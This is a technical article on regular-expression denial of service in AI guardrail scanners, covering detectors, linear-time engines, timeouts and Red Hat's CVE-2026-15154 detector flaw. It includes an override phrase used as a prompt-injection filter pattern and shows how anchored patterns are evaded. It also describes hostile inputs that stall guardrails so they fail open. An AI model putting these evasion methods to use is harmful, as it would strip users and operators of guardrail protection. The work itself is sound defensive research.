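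None of the five tools analyzes the program around the pattern, where a length limit may make a slow pattern harmless. Coding agents can check for such a limit. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found a ReDoS flaw in ua-parser-js. This library identifies a visitor's browser and device and has about 46.5 million downloads a week. Codex traced the device name from the request header to the pattern, checked whether anything limited its length, and confirmed the slow match by running a test input. The library capped the length of other headers but had no cap on this path.

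A program can still be slow when all its patterns are safe. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in Python's standard library that replaces variable names in a text. It searches for one name, rebuilds the whole text with the replacement, and searches again. With many names in a long text, the copying alone makes the work quadratic. A guardrail that masks personal data one match at a time could have the same problem. ShadowProbe uses a language model to write inputs of increasing size, then runs them and measures how the time grows. It found 162 new flaws of many kinds in five large projects, and the maintainers have confirmed 84 so far. Testing a scanner this way has the advantage of measuring the complete inspection.

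### Automatic repair

Mahassadi and colleagues also gave the 537 patterns that their combined rule marked as vulnerable to a repair tool, RegexScalpel, and tested its suggestions with the same five detectors. It suggested a repair for 401 of them, and 364 of the repaired patterns passed. That is 91% of the suggestions, but only 68% of the vulnerable patterns, and the public library accounts for most of the successes:

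| Source of the patterns | Vulnerable | Repair suggested | Repair passed | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegexLib | 440 | 339 | 332 | 75% |
| Code before repair | 61 | 26 | 13 | 21% |
| Code after repair | 36 | 36 | 19 | 53% |

For the patterns from real programs, the tool succeeded with 32 out of 97, or a third.

Passing shows only that the detectors no longer flag the pattern. RegexScalpel often limits a repetition to 500 or adds `^` and `$` at the ends, and either change can alter what the pattern matches. The anchors may do no harm in a web form, where a pattern should describe the whole field anyway. In a scanner, they would let attackers evade the pattern easily. For example, `^ignore.*previous.*instructions$` matches only if the phrase takes up the whole text, so adding "Please" at the front would prevent a match. The limit of 500 is less harmful, but as calculated above,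 it still leaves about a second of work on a hostile text of 100,000 characters.

Repairs made by people can also fail. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, publishes a record of a slow pattern in jquery-validation, a library for checking web forms, that received a second entry in the public vulnerability lists because the first repair was incomplete. Anyone who replaces a scanner's pattern should therefore run the old and new versions on the same attacks and harmless texts, and compare their verdicts as well as their running times.

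### Patterns written by language models

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) extracted some 1,200 patterns from code that ChatGPT had written for real users between April 2023 and May 2024. Using four of the same five detectors, they classified 29% as vulnerable. They think this figure overstates the real danger, since many of the patterns would never process untrusted input. None of the conversations included a warning from the model that a pattern might be vulnerable to ReDoS.

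The 29% for ChatGPT's patterns and the 15% for RegexLib's are hard to compare because the individual tools gave conflicting results. Saferegex flagged 47% of ChatGPT's patterns and 21% of RegexLib's. ReScue, which flags a pattern only if it finds a text that is actually slow to match, flagged 2% and 7%, and Revealer flagged 1% and 7%. Mahassadi and colleagues suspect that many of Saferegex's verdicts are false alarms. ChatGPT's patterns may therefore have been no worse than the ones programmers were already copying from RegexLib.

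All of those conversations involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,050 web applications written by newer models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that each model tends to repeat the same insecure coding patterns, even in applications with different purposes.

The study's main examples are flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, so it does not show how often newer models write slow patterns. If models also repeat slow patterns from one application to another, an attacker who finds one would have a good idea of where to look in other applications written by the same model.

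### Whether attackers exploit slow patterns

Researchers and software maintainers disagree about how dangerous slow patterns are in practice. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of an attack that exploited ReDoS. They quote a critic who calls the reports "malicious noise", and they list several reports that maintainers have formally disputed. The critics have a point, because only seven of the 35 research papers in the review considered whether an attacker's text could reach the pattern in a complete application. Many of the 35 also assumed inputs of 100,000 characters or more, although common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000.

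Mahassadi and colleagues come to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 490 ReDoS entries from the US National Vulnerability Database, 286 of them published between 2019 and 2023. They found 277 of those 286 (97%) on a list of about 5,000 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. If this holds up, they write, ReDoS may be the type of flaw that attackers are most likely to exploit. Yet none of the 490 appears in the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains as "the authoritative source" on exploited vulnerabilities.

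The list comes from *Mining Five Years of Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Khoury, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors also worked on the 2026 study. The list combines the government catalogue with data from two security companies, Secureworks and GreyNoise, and from the virus scanner ClamAV. Since the catalogue contains no ReDoS entries, all 277 must come from the other three sources, but the 2026 study does not report how many came from each or what counted as evidence. GreyNoise operates sensors that can record attempted attacks. ClamAV recognises malicious files, and if it contributed a list of the flaws it has signatures for, an entry would show only that someone had written a signature.

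Other estimates make the 97% hard to believe. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which drew on GreyNoise and several other sources, found signs of exploitation for 6.4% of all published vulnerabilities over six and a half years. The security company VulnCheck (2026) estimates that about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) counts 6,470 entries in catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, against 418,263 recorded vulnerabilities, which is 1.5% even if no flaw is listed twice. For the 97% to be right, ReDoS flaws would have to be at least fifteen times as likely to be exploited as the average flaw. They would also make up one in 18 entries on the list, although they account for about one in 440 of the vulnerabilities in the study.

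The study's other indicators do not point to unusually heavy exploitation either. Almost half of the ReDoS entries link to a demonstration of the flaw, compared with about a quarter of the rest, but a demonstration may need only a single line of text. None of the ReDoS entries link to Metasploit or Exploit-DB, two well-known collections of attack code. A standard score that predicts exploitation was slightly lower for ReDoS flaws than for others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mahassadi and colleagues conclude that such indicators are unreliable for ReDoS, but it seems more likely that the list is unreliable.

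However, the absence of ReDoS from the government catalogue is only weak evidence that attackers don't exploit it. The catalogue had 1,766 entries in November 2026, or about 0.4% of all recorded vulnerabilities. At that rate, one would expect only two of 490 ReDoS flaws to be listed, so finding none could easily be chance. Attacks of this kind may also go unreported, since the victim sees only a busy processor and the attacker leaves nothing behind.

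The usual objection, that an attacker's text may never reach the slow pattern, carries less weight for scanners than for most software, because scanners are built to run patterns on strangers' text. The text does not always have to be long, either. A May 2026 security advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a slow pattern in multiparty, a library that processes file uploads. A header of about 8 kilobytes is enough to trigger it, so limiting the size of uploads reduces the risk but does not remove it.

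## Pattern engines that guarantee linear time

A single overlooked slow pattern can still stall a scanner that uses a backtracking engine, even after the other slow patterns have been rewritten. A linear-time engine does not backtrack, and for a fixed pattern, its matching time grows at most in proportion to the length of the text, even if an attacker wrote the text.

Ken Thompson published the basic method in 1968, but most programming languages adopted backtracking instead. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, traces this to a free library by Henry Spencer, which became the basis for the engines of Perl, Python and PCRE. Spencer did not know of a faster algorithm, but he warned in the library's documentation that "replacing the insides of egrep with this code would be a mistake". The Unix search tool egrep already used a faster method.

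### Thompson's method

A backtracking engine tries the possible ways to match a pattern one at a time, whereas Thompson's method follows them all at once. An engine using Thompson's method keeps a list of the places in the pattern that a match could have reached. It updates the list for each character of the text and never goes back to an earlier character.

Cloudflare's reduced pattern, `.*.*=.*`, has four places: the first wildcard (A), the second wildcard (B), the equals sign (C) and the last wildcard (D). A match can start at A, B or C, because a wildcard may match nothing. The table shows what happens on the text `x=x`.

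| Character read | Places that accept it | Places the match could be at next |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | A, B, C |
| `x` | A, B | A, B, C |
| `=` | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

Since D can also match nothing, the pattern is complete as soon as the engine reads the equals sign, a point that backtracking took six attempts to reach.

After the `x`, both A and B lead to B and C, but the list contains each place only once. The number of ways to divide the text between the two wildcards keeps growing, but the list never has more than four entries. On 10,000 x's with no equals sign, the engine checks three places per character, or 30,000 in total, compared with about 334 billion steps for backtracking.

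A pattern with *m* places needs at most *m* checks per character, so a text of *n* characters needs at most *n* × *m* checks. Updating the list takes similarly little work, because Thompson's construction adds branching points so that each place has at most two onward links. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) gives a looser limit of *n* × *m*², which also covers machines where any place can lead to any other. Both limits are linear in the length of the text.

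To find a match that starts anywhere, the engine adds the pattern's starting position to its list of current positions at every character. It doesn't need to start over, so Stack Overflow's `\s+$` would take roughly 20,000 checks instead of 200 million on the run of spaces that took the site down.

Cox compared the two methods on a pattern of 29 optional a's followed by 29 required ones. Perl took more than 60 seconds to match it against a text of 29 a's, while Cox's implementation of Thompson's method took 20 microseconds. For the same test with 100 a's, he estimated over 10¹⁵ years for Perl and measured less than 200 microseconds for Thompson's method.

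Linear time can still be slow. If a scanner runs 1,000 patterns with 50 places each on a text of 100,000 characters, it may make up to 5 billion checks, which would take 50 seconds at 100 million a second. Many engines therefore store each list of places they encounter, along with the list that follows it for each character. A stored list is called a deterministic state, because the engine is in exactly one of them at a time. Ordinary text keeps producing the same few lists, so most characters need only one lookup, however large the pattern is. When the store is full, the engine can empty it and start again.

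### Memoization and derivatives

A backtracking engine can also achieve linear time on many patterns through memoization. Whenever an attempt fails, the engine records the place in the pattern and the position in the text, and it never tries that combination again. Without memoization, an engine matching `^(\d+,?)+$` needs about 1.1 trillion attempts to reject 40 digits followed by a letter. For example, it tries starting a new number at the 30th digit once for every way of dividing the first 29 digits, whereas an engine with memoization does so only once in total.

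The number of combinations, *n* × *m*, limits the work but also determines the memory required. A pattern with 1,000 places and a text of 100,000 characters need 100 million entries, or 12.5 megabytes at one bit each. Thompson's method stores only the current list and the next one.

Memoization also has to cover every kind of repetition. Perl had reportedly used it since version 5.6, but Cox found that Perl's matching time still grew exponentially on his test pattern.

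Microsoft's .NET platform offers a third method, based on derivatives. The derivative of a pattern with respect to a character is the pattern that the rest of the text must match after the engine reads that character. For `a*a*b`, reading an `a` gives `a*a*b|a*b`, since the `a` may belong to either repetition. Reading another `a` gives `a*a*b|a*b|a*b`. The engine deletes the duplicate `a*b`, which restores the previous pattern, so the pattern stops growing. The engine stores each derivative as a deterministic state, just as other engines store lists of places.

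### What these engines cannot match

A list of places records how far a match could have reached, but not which text led there. Linear-time engines therefore leave out backreferences, which require the text to repeat something that an earlier part of the pattern matched. For example, `(cat|dog)\1` matches "catcat" and "dogdog" but not "catdog". Cox notes that matching with backreferences is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all such patterns, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Memoization doesn't solve this either, because an attempt that failed after "cat" might succeed after "dog".

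Most linear-time engines also lack lookaround, which tests the text before or after a point without including it in the match. Google's RE2 excludes both features but accepts most other Perl syntax, including groups that extract part of a match.

Unlike backreferences, lookahead (lookaround that tests the text that follows) is compatible with Thompson's approach in principle. *Translation of Regular Expression with Lookahead into Finite State Automaton* (2026) describes how to convert patterns with lookahead into a machine that matches efficiently, provided that the program doesn't need to extract parts of the match. A scanner that only decides whether a rule matches would meet that condition.

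### The engines in programming languages

In the 2025 revision of their review, Bhuiyan and colleagues compared the engines built into nine programming languages and rated only Rust and Go as safe.

| Language | Rating | Main defence | Must the developer switch it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, Go | safe | Thompson's method | no |
| C# | partly defended | derivatives | yes |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | partly defended | a second engine that does not backtrack | yes |
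| Ruby | partly defended | memoization | no |
| Java | partly defended | limited memoization | no |
| PHP, Perl | partly defended | limits on backtracking or recursion | no |
| Python | not safe | none | |

They also tested the defences on 1,000 patterns from open-source programs. A detection tool had predicted that 500 were exponential and 500 were polynomial (matching time grows with the square, the cube or a higher power of the text's length). They ran each pattern on an attack text in an old and a new version of each engine, with any optional defences switched on. They counted a pattern as exponential if a match took over five seconds with fewer than 500 repetitions of the attack string.

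The new versions had far fewer slow patterns. C# and JavaScript had no exponential cases left, but Ruby and Java still had some, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. The researchers switched on the optional defences, so these results are better than a developer would get by default. For instance, they write that a pattern that is dangerous in Node.js 15 is safe in Node.js 20, but this is true only if the developer has enabled the second engine.

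The result for Ruby conflicts with the claim that version 3.2, which introduced memoization in December 2022, ended ReDoS in Ruby. Ruby cannot use memoization for some patterns, such as those with backreferences. *Translation of Regular Expression with Lookahead into Finite State Automaton*, from August 2026, gives an example that takes exponential time in current Ruby.

Python and Java do not seem to have changed much either. In February 2026, *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* still listed both among the languages with backtracking engines. Python's engine is especially relevant to guardrails because many of them are written in Python.

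### Why bounded quantifiers are a problem

Replacing `.*` with `.{0,50}` usually adds work in a linear-time engine, although it can save a lot of work in a backtracking one. The linear-time engine has no counter, so it expands the repetition into copies. In Cox's example, `e{3,5}` becomes `eeee?e?`. A repetition of up to 1,000 therefore becomes about 1,000 copies, even though it takes only a few characters to write.

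The table shows the effect on the prompt-injection filter from the previous section, for a text of 100,000 characters.

| Pattern | Places after expansion | Most checks possible | Time at 100 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ignore.*previous.*instructions` | 28 | 2.8 million | 0.03 seconds |
| the same with `.{0,50}` | 126 | 12.6 million | 0.13 seconds |
| the same with `.{0,500}` | 1,026 | 103 million | 1 second |

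The original pattern, which could keep a backtracking engine busy for 1.8 hours, is now the cheapest of the three.

Bounded quantifiers also make the store of deterministic states less effective, because the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the bound. To find every place where a match for `a.{2}` (an `a` followed by any two characters) ends, the engine has to track which of the last three characters were an `a`, which takes 2³ = 8 states. The pattern `a.{k}` takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ states, which is a 302-digit number when *k* is 1,000.

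An engine never builds them all, because it creates at most one new state per character. But an attacker can vary the positions of the a's so that nearly every character leads to a state the engine has not built before. The engine then has to check up to about 1,000 places for each character and store a result it will probably never use again. The time is still linear in the length of the text, but each character may take hundreds of times as long as usual.

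Turoňová, Holík and colleagues (2022), in *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful*, built a tool that generates such texts and tested it on 8,099 real patterns whose repetition limits add up to more than 20, using texts of about 50 megabytes. The table shows the results of their most effective strategy, with Python's backtracking engine for comparison. SRM is a derivative-based engine from Microsoft researchers, and Hyperscan is Intel's engine for network security.

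| Engine | Average time on random text | Patterns over 10 seconds | Patterns over 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE2 | 0.14 seconds | 1,116 | 110 |
| Rust | 0.07 seconds | 295 | 96 |
| grep | 0.04 seconds | 1,181 | 216 |
| SRM | 1.02 seconds | 391 | 272 |
| Hyperscan | 0.07 seconds | 3 | 0 |
| Python | 0.69 seconds | 1,503 | 218 |

One of the patterns, a rule from the intrusion detector Snort, matches `Oid=` followed by 1,000 characters without a line break. On repeated copies of `Oid=`, RE2 took 228 seconds, about 1,600 times its average on random text. The Rust engine took 97 seconds, and grep took less than one second.

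Among about 435,000 patterns without large bounds, the researchers found only seven that took a linear-time engine more than 100 seconds, and none of these slowdowns occurred in RE2 or Rust.

These attacks are much weaker than those on backtracking engines, because the text has to be megabytes long. At the rate in the `Oid=` example, RE2 would need about half a second for 100,000 characters. An input-size cap works well because halving the cap halves the worst-case matching time.

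Network scanners can still be overloaded, because they have very little time for each packet. Turoňová and colleagues adapted their tool to Hyperscan, which first searches for the fixed strings in a pattern and only then checks the parts between them. They repeated a text containing all the fixed strings so that Hyperscan always reached the slower second stage. With 9,000-byte packets, 32 of 1,112 Snort patterns ran more than 100 times slower than on random text. On an NVIDIA network card with hardware pattern matching, 92 of 617 patterns ran more than 100 times slower, with a maximum slowdown of 2,194 times.

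Snort's developers replied that the weakness was in Hyperscan and that Snort already mitigates it with timeouts and a limit on the length of packets it matches. Turoňová and colleagues object that an attacker could put the malicious content at the end of a packet, where Snort might not scan it, and Snort would then fail open. NVIDIA confirmed that the problem came from a conceptual limitation of its engine, and the researchers planned to work with the company on a fix.

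A better remedy is an engine that can count. Turoňová and colleagues had already built a prototype that replaces the copies with a set of numbers, one for each match in progress. When the prototype reads a character, it can add one to every number in a single operation. In 2022 they considered it too immature for production, but suggested building the technique into RE2 or Hyperscan.

### Limits on repetition and memory

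Repetition counts can make a compiled pattern very large, so linear-time engines restrict the patterns they accept. RE2 rejects any repetition count above 1,000. According to Google, RE2's parser, compiler and matching engines all work within a configurable memory budget, by default 8 megabytes per pattern. The Rust engine has no fixed maximum for repetition, but by default it rejects patterns that take up more than 10 megabytes once compiled, such as `.{12345}`.

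These limits mostly take effect when the scanner loads its rules, before it receives any content. The operator can then correct the rejected pattern, unless the program silently skips it and runs without that rule.

Memory can also run out during a match. For a single pattern, RE2 then stops storing deterministic states and switches to the slower list method, so the result is still correct. `RE2::Set`, which searches for many patterns at once, instead returns "no match" and reports the memory error separately, so a scanner that doesn't check for the error will fail open.

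The limits need testing as well. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-24713 (GCVE-0-2022-24713)* (2022) describes a bug in the Rust engine that let specially written patterns bypass the engine's protection against slow parsing. Most scanners use patterns written by their own developers and would not have been at risk, but a service that lets customers add rules would have been.

### Moving an existing rule set

The main benefit of changing engines is that an operator can calculate the worst case from the input-size cap and the size of the patterns, without searching each new rule for hidden backtracking. Bhuiyan and colleagues measured the effect by attacking small web applications that used libraries with known slow patterns, sending 100 requests a second for ten seconds. With attack texts of 5,000 characters, 75% of ordinary requests to the application using the library semgrep timed out. None did after the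 researchers replaced Python's engine with RE2. For another library, black, the share fell from 72% to 14%.

Some rules become simpler with a linear-time engine. Atomic groups and possessive quantifiers, which RE2 and the Rust engine don't support, are rarely needed without backtracking. The original prompt injection filter and Stack Overflow's `\s+$` can be used again. Bounds added only for speed should also be removed. If a bound prevents false alarms, a program can instead find the words separately and measure the distance between them.

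Backreferences are easy to replace when the captured text has only a few possible values. For example, `(["'])secret\1`, which finds the word in matching quotation marks, becomes `"secret"|'secret'`. Finding any repeated word requires ordinary program code instead.

Lookaround requires more care. Suppose a rule uses `ignore (?!case)` to find "ignore" unless the next word is "case", as in the harmless phrase "ignore case". A program that replaces this rule has to check the word after each "ignore" separately. If it instead searched the whole text for both "ignore" and "ignore case", and raised an alarm only when it found the first but not the second, an attacker could disable the rule by including "ignore case" anywhere in the text.

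The amount of rewriting depends on the rules, and security rules appear harder than most to move to a linear-time engine. Turoňová and colleagues' tool, which does not handle lookaround or backreferences, rejected 16,094 of 22,425 Snort patterns, though a production engine would probably accept some of these. Of the patterns it accepted, about 18% had repetition limits of 20 or more, compared with about 2% in the researchers' general collection. NVIDIA's compiler accepted only 617 of the 1,112 Snort patterns with such limits.

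Even a pattern that needs no rewriting may behave differently in the new engine. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study of eight programming languages in which 25% of patterns differed in meaning or speed between languages. They also had to leave one library out of their own RE2 test because that engine caused a stack overflow. It is therefore worth running both engines on real traffic and comparing their verdicts before switching.

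An operator can keep the old engine for the few patterns that are hard to rewrite, but each match it runs still needs a limit on time or number of steps.

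## Red Hat's guardrail detector in 2026: no time limit on a match

In July 2026 Red Hat disclosed CVE-2026-15154, a flaw in a guardrail component that used a backtracking engine with no limit on matching. Each request supplied both the pattern and the text, so four short requests could stop the component.

### How the detector works

The guardrails-detectors component is part of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI models. Applications normally reach it through the Guardrails Orchestrator. The orchestrator uses detectors to check the text entering and leaving a language model, according to Red Hat's *Configuring the Guardrails Orchestrator service*. Some detectors are classifiers, while the built-in one searches for patterns.

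A request to the built-in detector contains a list of texts and a list of patterns to look for. The example in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* asks for `credit-card` and `email`, two patterns that come with the detector. The detector treated any entry that did not name one of its own patterns as a new pattern. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2498188 (CVE-2026-15154)* (2026), it passed the entry unchanged to `re.finditer()`, the Python standard library function that finds every match in a text. The code labelled the results "custom-regex", so its developers evidently meant to accept patterns from callers.

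The detector did not limit the length or complexity of the pattern, the length of the text or the time a match could take. Red Hat's example request combines the pattern `(a+)+$` with a text of about 48 a's and an exclamation mark. The default installation starts four workers, and each such request occupies one of them indefinitely. Once all four are busy, either the whole service stops or users can reach the model without any checks, depending on how the operator has configured the orchestrator.

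### Why the example takes so long

The pattern `(a+)+$` matches one or more groups of a's followed by the end of the text. The exclamation mark prevents a match, but a backtracking engine discovers this only after trying every way to form the groups. For the text `aaa!`, it makes seven attempts from the first character:

| Attempt | Groups | Next character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `aaa` | `!` | fails |
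| 2 | `aa`, `a` | `!` | fails |
| 3 | `aa` | `a` | fails |
| 4 | `a`, `aa` | `!` | fails |
| 5 | `a`, `a`, `a` | `!` | fails |
| 6 | `a`, `a` | `a` | fails |
| 7 | `a` | `a` | fails |

The engine makes 2ⁿ − 1 attempts for *n* a's, so each additional `a` roughly doubles the work. It then starts again from the second `a`, the third and so on, which together double the total. For 48 a's, the total is about 563 trillion attempts, which would take 65 days at 100 million a second.

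Kordonsky and colleagues measured the same kind of growth in a matchmaking website written by the model Grok. The site's search function built a pattern from whatever a visitor typed, much as Red Hat's detector did. They timed a slow pattern in JavaScript on runs of a's followed by an exclamation mark. The last three rows of the table extrapolate from their results by doubling the time for each extra character.

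| Number of a's | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 15 | 0.24 milliseconds |
| 20 | 6.54 milliseconds |
| 25 | 208 milliseconds |
| 30 | 6,655 milliseconds |
| 40 (extrapolated) | 1.9 hours |
| 48 (extrapolated) | 20 days |
| 60 (extrapolated) | 226 years |

The time grows by a factor of 32 from 25 to 30 characters, which is five doublings. The figure of 20 days is only a rough estimate for Red Hat's example, because the researchers withheld their pattern and JavaScript's engine differs from Python's. An attacker can lengthen the outage by adding a few more a's.

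Length limits would not have prevented this attack, since the pattern has only six characters and a 30-character text can take several seconds to process. Testing patterns before release would not have helped either, because the pattern arrives with the request. A service that needs custom patterns can run them in a linear-time engine and limit the size of the compiled pattern. It can also let an administrator register patterns in advance, so callers can only choose from a list of names.

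### Severity and repair

Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. The attack is easy and requires no account, but end users do not normally call the detector directly. Rob Geada, who maintains the project, confirmed that their requests go through the orchestrator or another intermediary, so an attacker needs access to a neighbouring part of the network. The flaw would score 7.5 if anyone on the internet could reach the detector. An intermediary that copied detector settings from a user's request would still pass the attack on.

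The score covers only the outage and includes no effect on system integrity, although Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* mentions "a bypass of guardrail protections" as a possible result. Even a low effect on integrity would raise the score to 7.1, in the "high" band. The higher score is probably more realistic for an operator whose orchestrator fails open.

The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, but it made that assessment within two hours of the flaw becoming public, so the assessment gives little evidence of what attackers did later.

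An internal audit using Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found the flaw. According to Red Hat's bug record, the audit was part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to the model to find flaws in their own products. In a customer FAQ, *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*, Red Hat declines to say whether it takes part.

The open-source project's developers had introduced the vulnerable code while moving the built-in detectors to Python, and it had never appeared in a numbered release. Customers received it because Red Hat built OpenShift AI directly from the project's development branch.

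Red Hat's security team received the audit's finding on 26 June, and the company published it on 8 July. Red Hat at first listed the fix as deferred. On 11 August it released OpenShift AI 3.3.6 with a new version of the detector, which it announced in *RHSA-2026:53263* (2026). By the end of September, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026) listed fixed versions for OpenShift AI 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4.

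The August announcement covers 18 vulnerabilities and does not describe how the detector's code changed, so an operator cannot tell from it whether the detector now rejects custom patterns, limits their running time or uses another engine. Sending Red Hat's example request to a test installation would at least show whether the new version can handle it.

### Slow patterns in vLLM and Giskard

The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server, wrote the slow patterns themselves. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to Regular Expression Denial of Service* (2025), an advisory published in May, lists four of them. Some search the model's output for calls to outside tools, so an attacker might exploit them by getting the model to produce text that is slow to match. The advisory gives a severity score of 4.3 and recommends stricter patterns and limits on text length.

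Those limits make more sense here than they would have for Red Hat's detector. The four patterns, such as `\{.*\}`, contain no nested repetition and take quadratic time at worst. The advisory exaggerates the danger of at least one of them. It gives `((((a|)+)+)+)` as an input that causes catastrophic backtracking, but that string is slow only when used as a pattern. As input, it is 13 characters long, and vLLM's pattern matches it in a few dozen steps.

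A second advisory from the same day, OSV's *vLLM has a Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS, Exponential Complexity) Vulnerability* (2025), describes a more serious case. Its pattern has several levels of repetition, and every 16 characters added to a hostile text multiply the matching time by about 24. Matching 54 characters took 0.025 seconds, and matching 102 took more than five minutes. During the match, the server may hold GPU memory that it needs for other users' requests. Version 0.9.0 of vLLM fixed the flaws in both advisories, but the repaired pattern still takes quadratic time.

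The danger of a custom pattern depends largely on who can supply it. Giskard, a tool for testing AI systems, had nearly the same flaw as Red Hat's detector. It passed users' patterns to Python's matcher without a timeout. But GCVE's *Giskard has a Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in RegexMatching Check* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity, because the patterns come from test definitions that developers write and run on their own machines.

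### Counting steps or measuring time

Engines can limit a match by counting its steps or timing it. The table shows how several engines do this.

| Engine | What it limits | Default | When a match reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCRE | steps | 10 million | returns an error code |
| PHP | steps | 1 million | returns `false` instead of 0 for "no match" |
| .NET | time | no limit | raises an exception |
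| Ruby 3.2 and later | time | no limit | raises an exception |
| Python's `re` | nothing | | |

A limit of one million steps stops `(a+)+$` after about a hundredth of a second, whether the text has 30 a's or 300. A step limit also gives the same result on a fast or slow machine, so developers can test whether any legitimate text reaches it. But some steps take longer than others, and a new version of an engine may count them differently, so it is hard to predict how long a million steps will take.

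A time limit directly controls how long a match can occupy a worker, though only approximately. According to *System\Text\RegularExpressions\Regex.Timeout.cs*, a file in .NET's source code, the engine checks the time at intervals and stops at the first check after the limit. Microsoft's *Best practices for regular expressions in .NET* tells developers to set a timeout whenever they process untrusted input. By default, .NET sets no limit.

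A program can sometimes add a time limit to an engine that has none. Java's engine has no timeout, but it reads the text through a function that the program can replace. Groovy's *Class RegexGuard* describes a replacement that checks the clock after every 512 characters read and raises an exception once the deadline has passed. A backtracking engine keeps rereading the same characters, so a runaway match soon triggers the check.

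### Stopping a match in Python

Red Hat's detector used Python's standard `re` module, whose functions don't accept a timeout. The simplest fix is to switch to `regex`, a separate library with nearly the same functions and an optional time limit.

A program can also ask the operating system to interrupt it with a signal after a set time. According to Python's *signal* documentation, a match on a large text may run to the end regardless of any signals. Schmitt (2008) reported this problem in *Check for signals during regular expression matches (issue846388)*, with Python using all of a processor core and not responding to the keyboard's interrupt command. Hoyt (2003) had already submitted a patch that made the engine check for signals during a match. Python's engine now includes such a check, so the documentation's warning is probably out of date for ordinary matching. Signals remain awkward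 in a web service because Python handles them only in a program's main thread.

Moving the match to a second thread does not help, because Python has no safe way to kill a thread. Standard Python also lets only one thread run Python code at a time. The engine keeps other threads from running Python code during a match, so a thread meant to stop the match after 100 milliseconds may not run until the match is over.

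A separate process is more reliable because the operating system can kill it whatever the engine is doing. The scanner sends the text and patterns to a helper process and, if no answer arrives by the deadline, kills the helper and starts a new one. Starting a process for every item would be slow, so scanners usually keep several ready. The scanner must kill the helper explicitly. With Python's standard process pools, a timeout on the result only ends the wait, and the match continues in the background.

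Some scanners combine these methods. *Detection Engine*, the documentation for a JavaScript security library, says the library uses a version of RE2 if it can, and otherwise a separate worker with a timeout. If neither is available, it uses the ordinary JavaScript engine without a timeout, which offers no more protection than Red Hat's detector did. An operator should therefore check which one is running.

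The operating system can also limit what each helper consumes. Linux can terminate a process once it has used a set amount of processor time. This limit counts all the processor time since the process started, so a helper that handles many items will eventually reach it even if none is slow. A memory limit prevents one scan from using up the machine's memory. Processor quotas for containers (isolated environments in which many services run) usually slow a process down without ending it, which protects neighbouring services but makes a runaway match take even longer.

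### One deadline for the whole scan

Most of these time limits apply to a single match, but a scan may involve hundreds. A code example from SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, allows 100 milliseconds per match. A scanner that runs 200 patterns with this limit could take 20 seconds on one text. If a request contains ten texts, as the format of Red Hat's detector allows, the scan could take 200 seconds. Finding every occurrence of a pattern can take even longer, because .NET's limit applies separately to each search for the next match.

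Groovy's guard can either give each match its own timeout or attach a single deadline to the text, which covers every later match on it. With a single deadline, very short matches may finish without a clock check, so a scanner with thousands of patterns should also check the time between patterns.

Without such a tool, a scanner can record its start time and check how much time remains before running each pattern. For example, with a limit of two seconds for the whole scan and 100 milliseconds for each match, 200 patterns that take one millisecond each finish in 0.2 seconds. If a hostile text makes every pattern use its full 100 milliseconds, the scanner stops after 20. It then has to report that the other 180 patterns did not run, or an attacker could use slow text to hide content that only the later patterns would detect.

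The program that calls the scanner usually has its own timeout, which should be slightly longer than the scanner's. If the caller times out first and retries, the scanner may work on several copies of the same item at once. With four workers, one slow request and three retries are enough to occupy all of them.

### Choosing the limit

A time limit that is too short stops legitimate scans. Microsoft's *RegexMatchTimeoutException Class* gives two usual reasons for a timeout: excessive backtracking, or a limit that is too low, "especially given high machine load". A match that needs 40 milliseconds of processor time will take about 160 if it shares a core with three other busy processes. It would then exceed a 100-millisecond limit, although nothing is wrong with the text or the pattern. An attacker could cause such timeouts on other people's content by keeping the machine busy.

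A limit on processor time avoids most of these false timeouts because it doesn't count the time a process spends waiting for a processor. It also doesn't count time spent waiting for a disk or network, so the scanner still needs a longer limit on elapsed time.

Microsoft's sample program responds to a timeout by trying again with a higher limit, first two seconds and then three. This is reasonable for a program that processes its own data, but in a scanner it would let each hostile text use up to five more seconds of processing time.

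The operator can choose a time limit by timing complete scans of real traffic at the busiest time of day, including the largest permitted items. The limit should be well above nearly all of the measured times. If only 99.9% of scans finished within it, a service that runs a million scans a day would leave 1,000 of them unfinished. If the slowest legitimate scan takes 0.6 seconds, a limit of two seconds is more than three times as long.

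The number of workers determines how much protection the limit provides. The table shows how many slow requests it takes to keep four workers busy.

| Time limit per scan | Slow requests needed |
|---|---|
| none | 4 in total |
| 60 seconds | 4 a minute |
| 20 seconds | 12 a minute |
| 2 seconds | 2 a second |
| 0.1 seconds | 40 a second |

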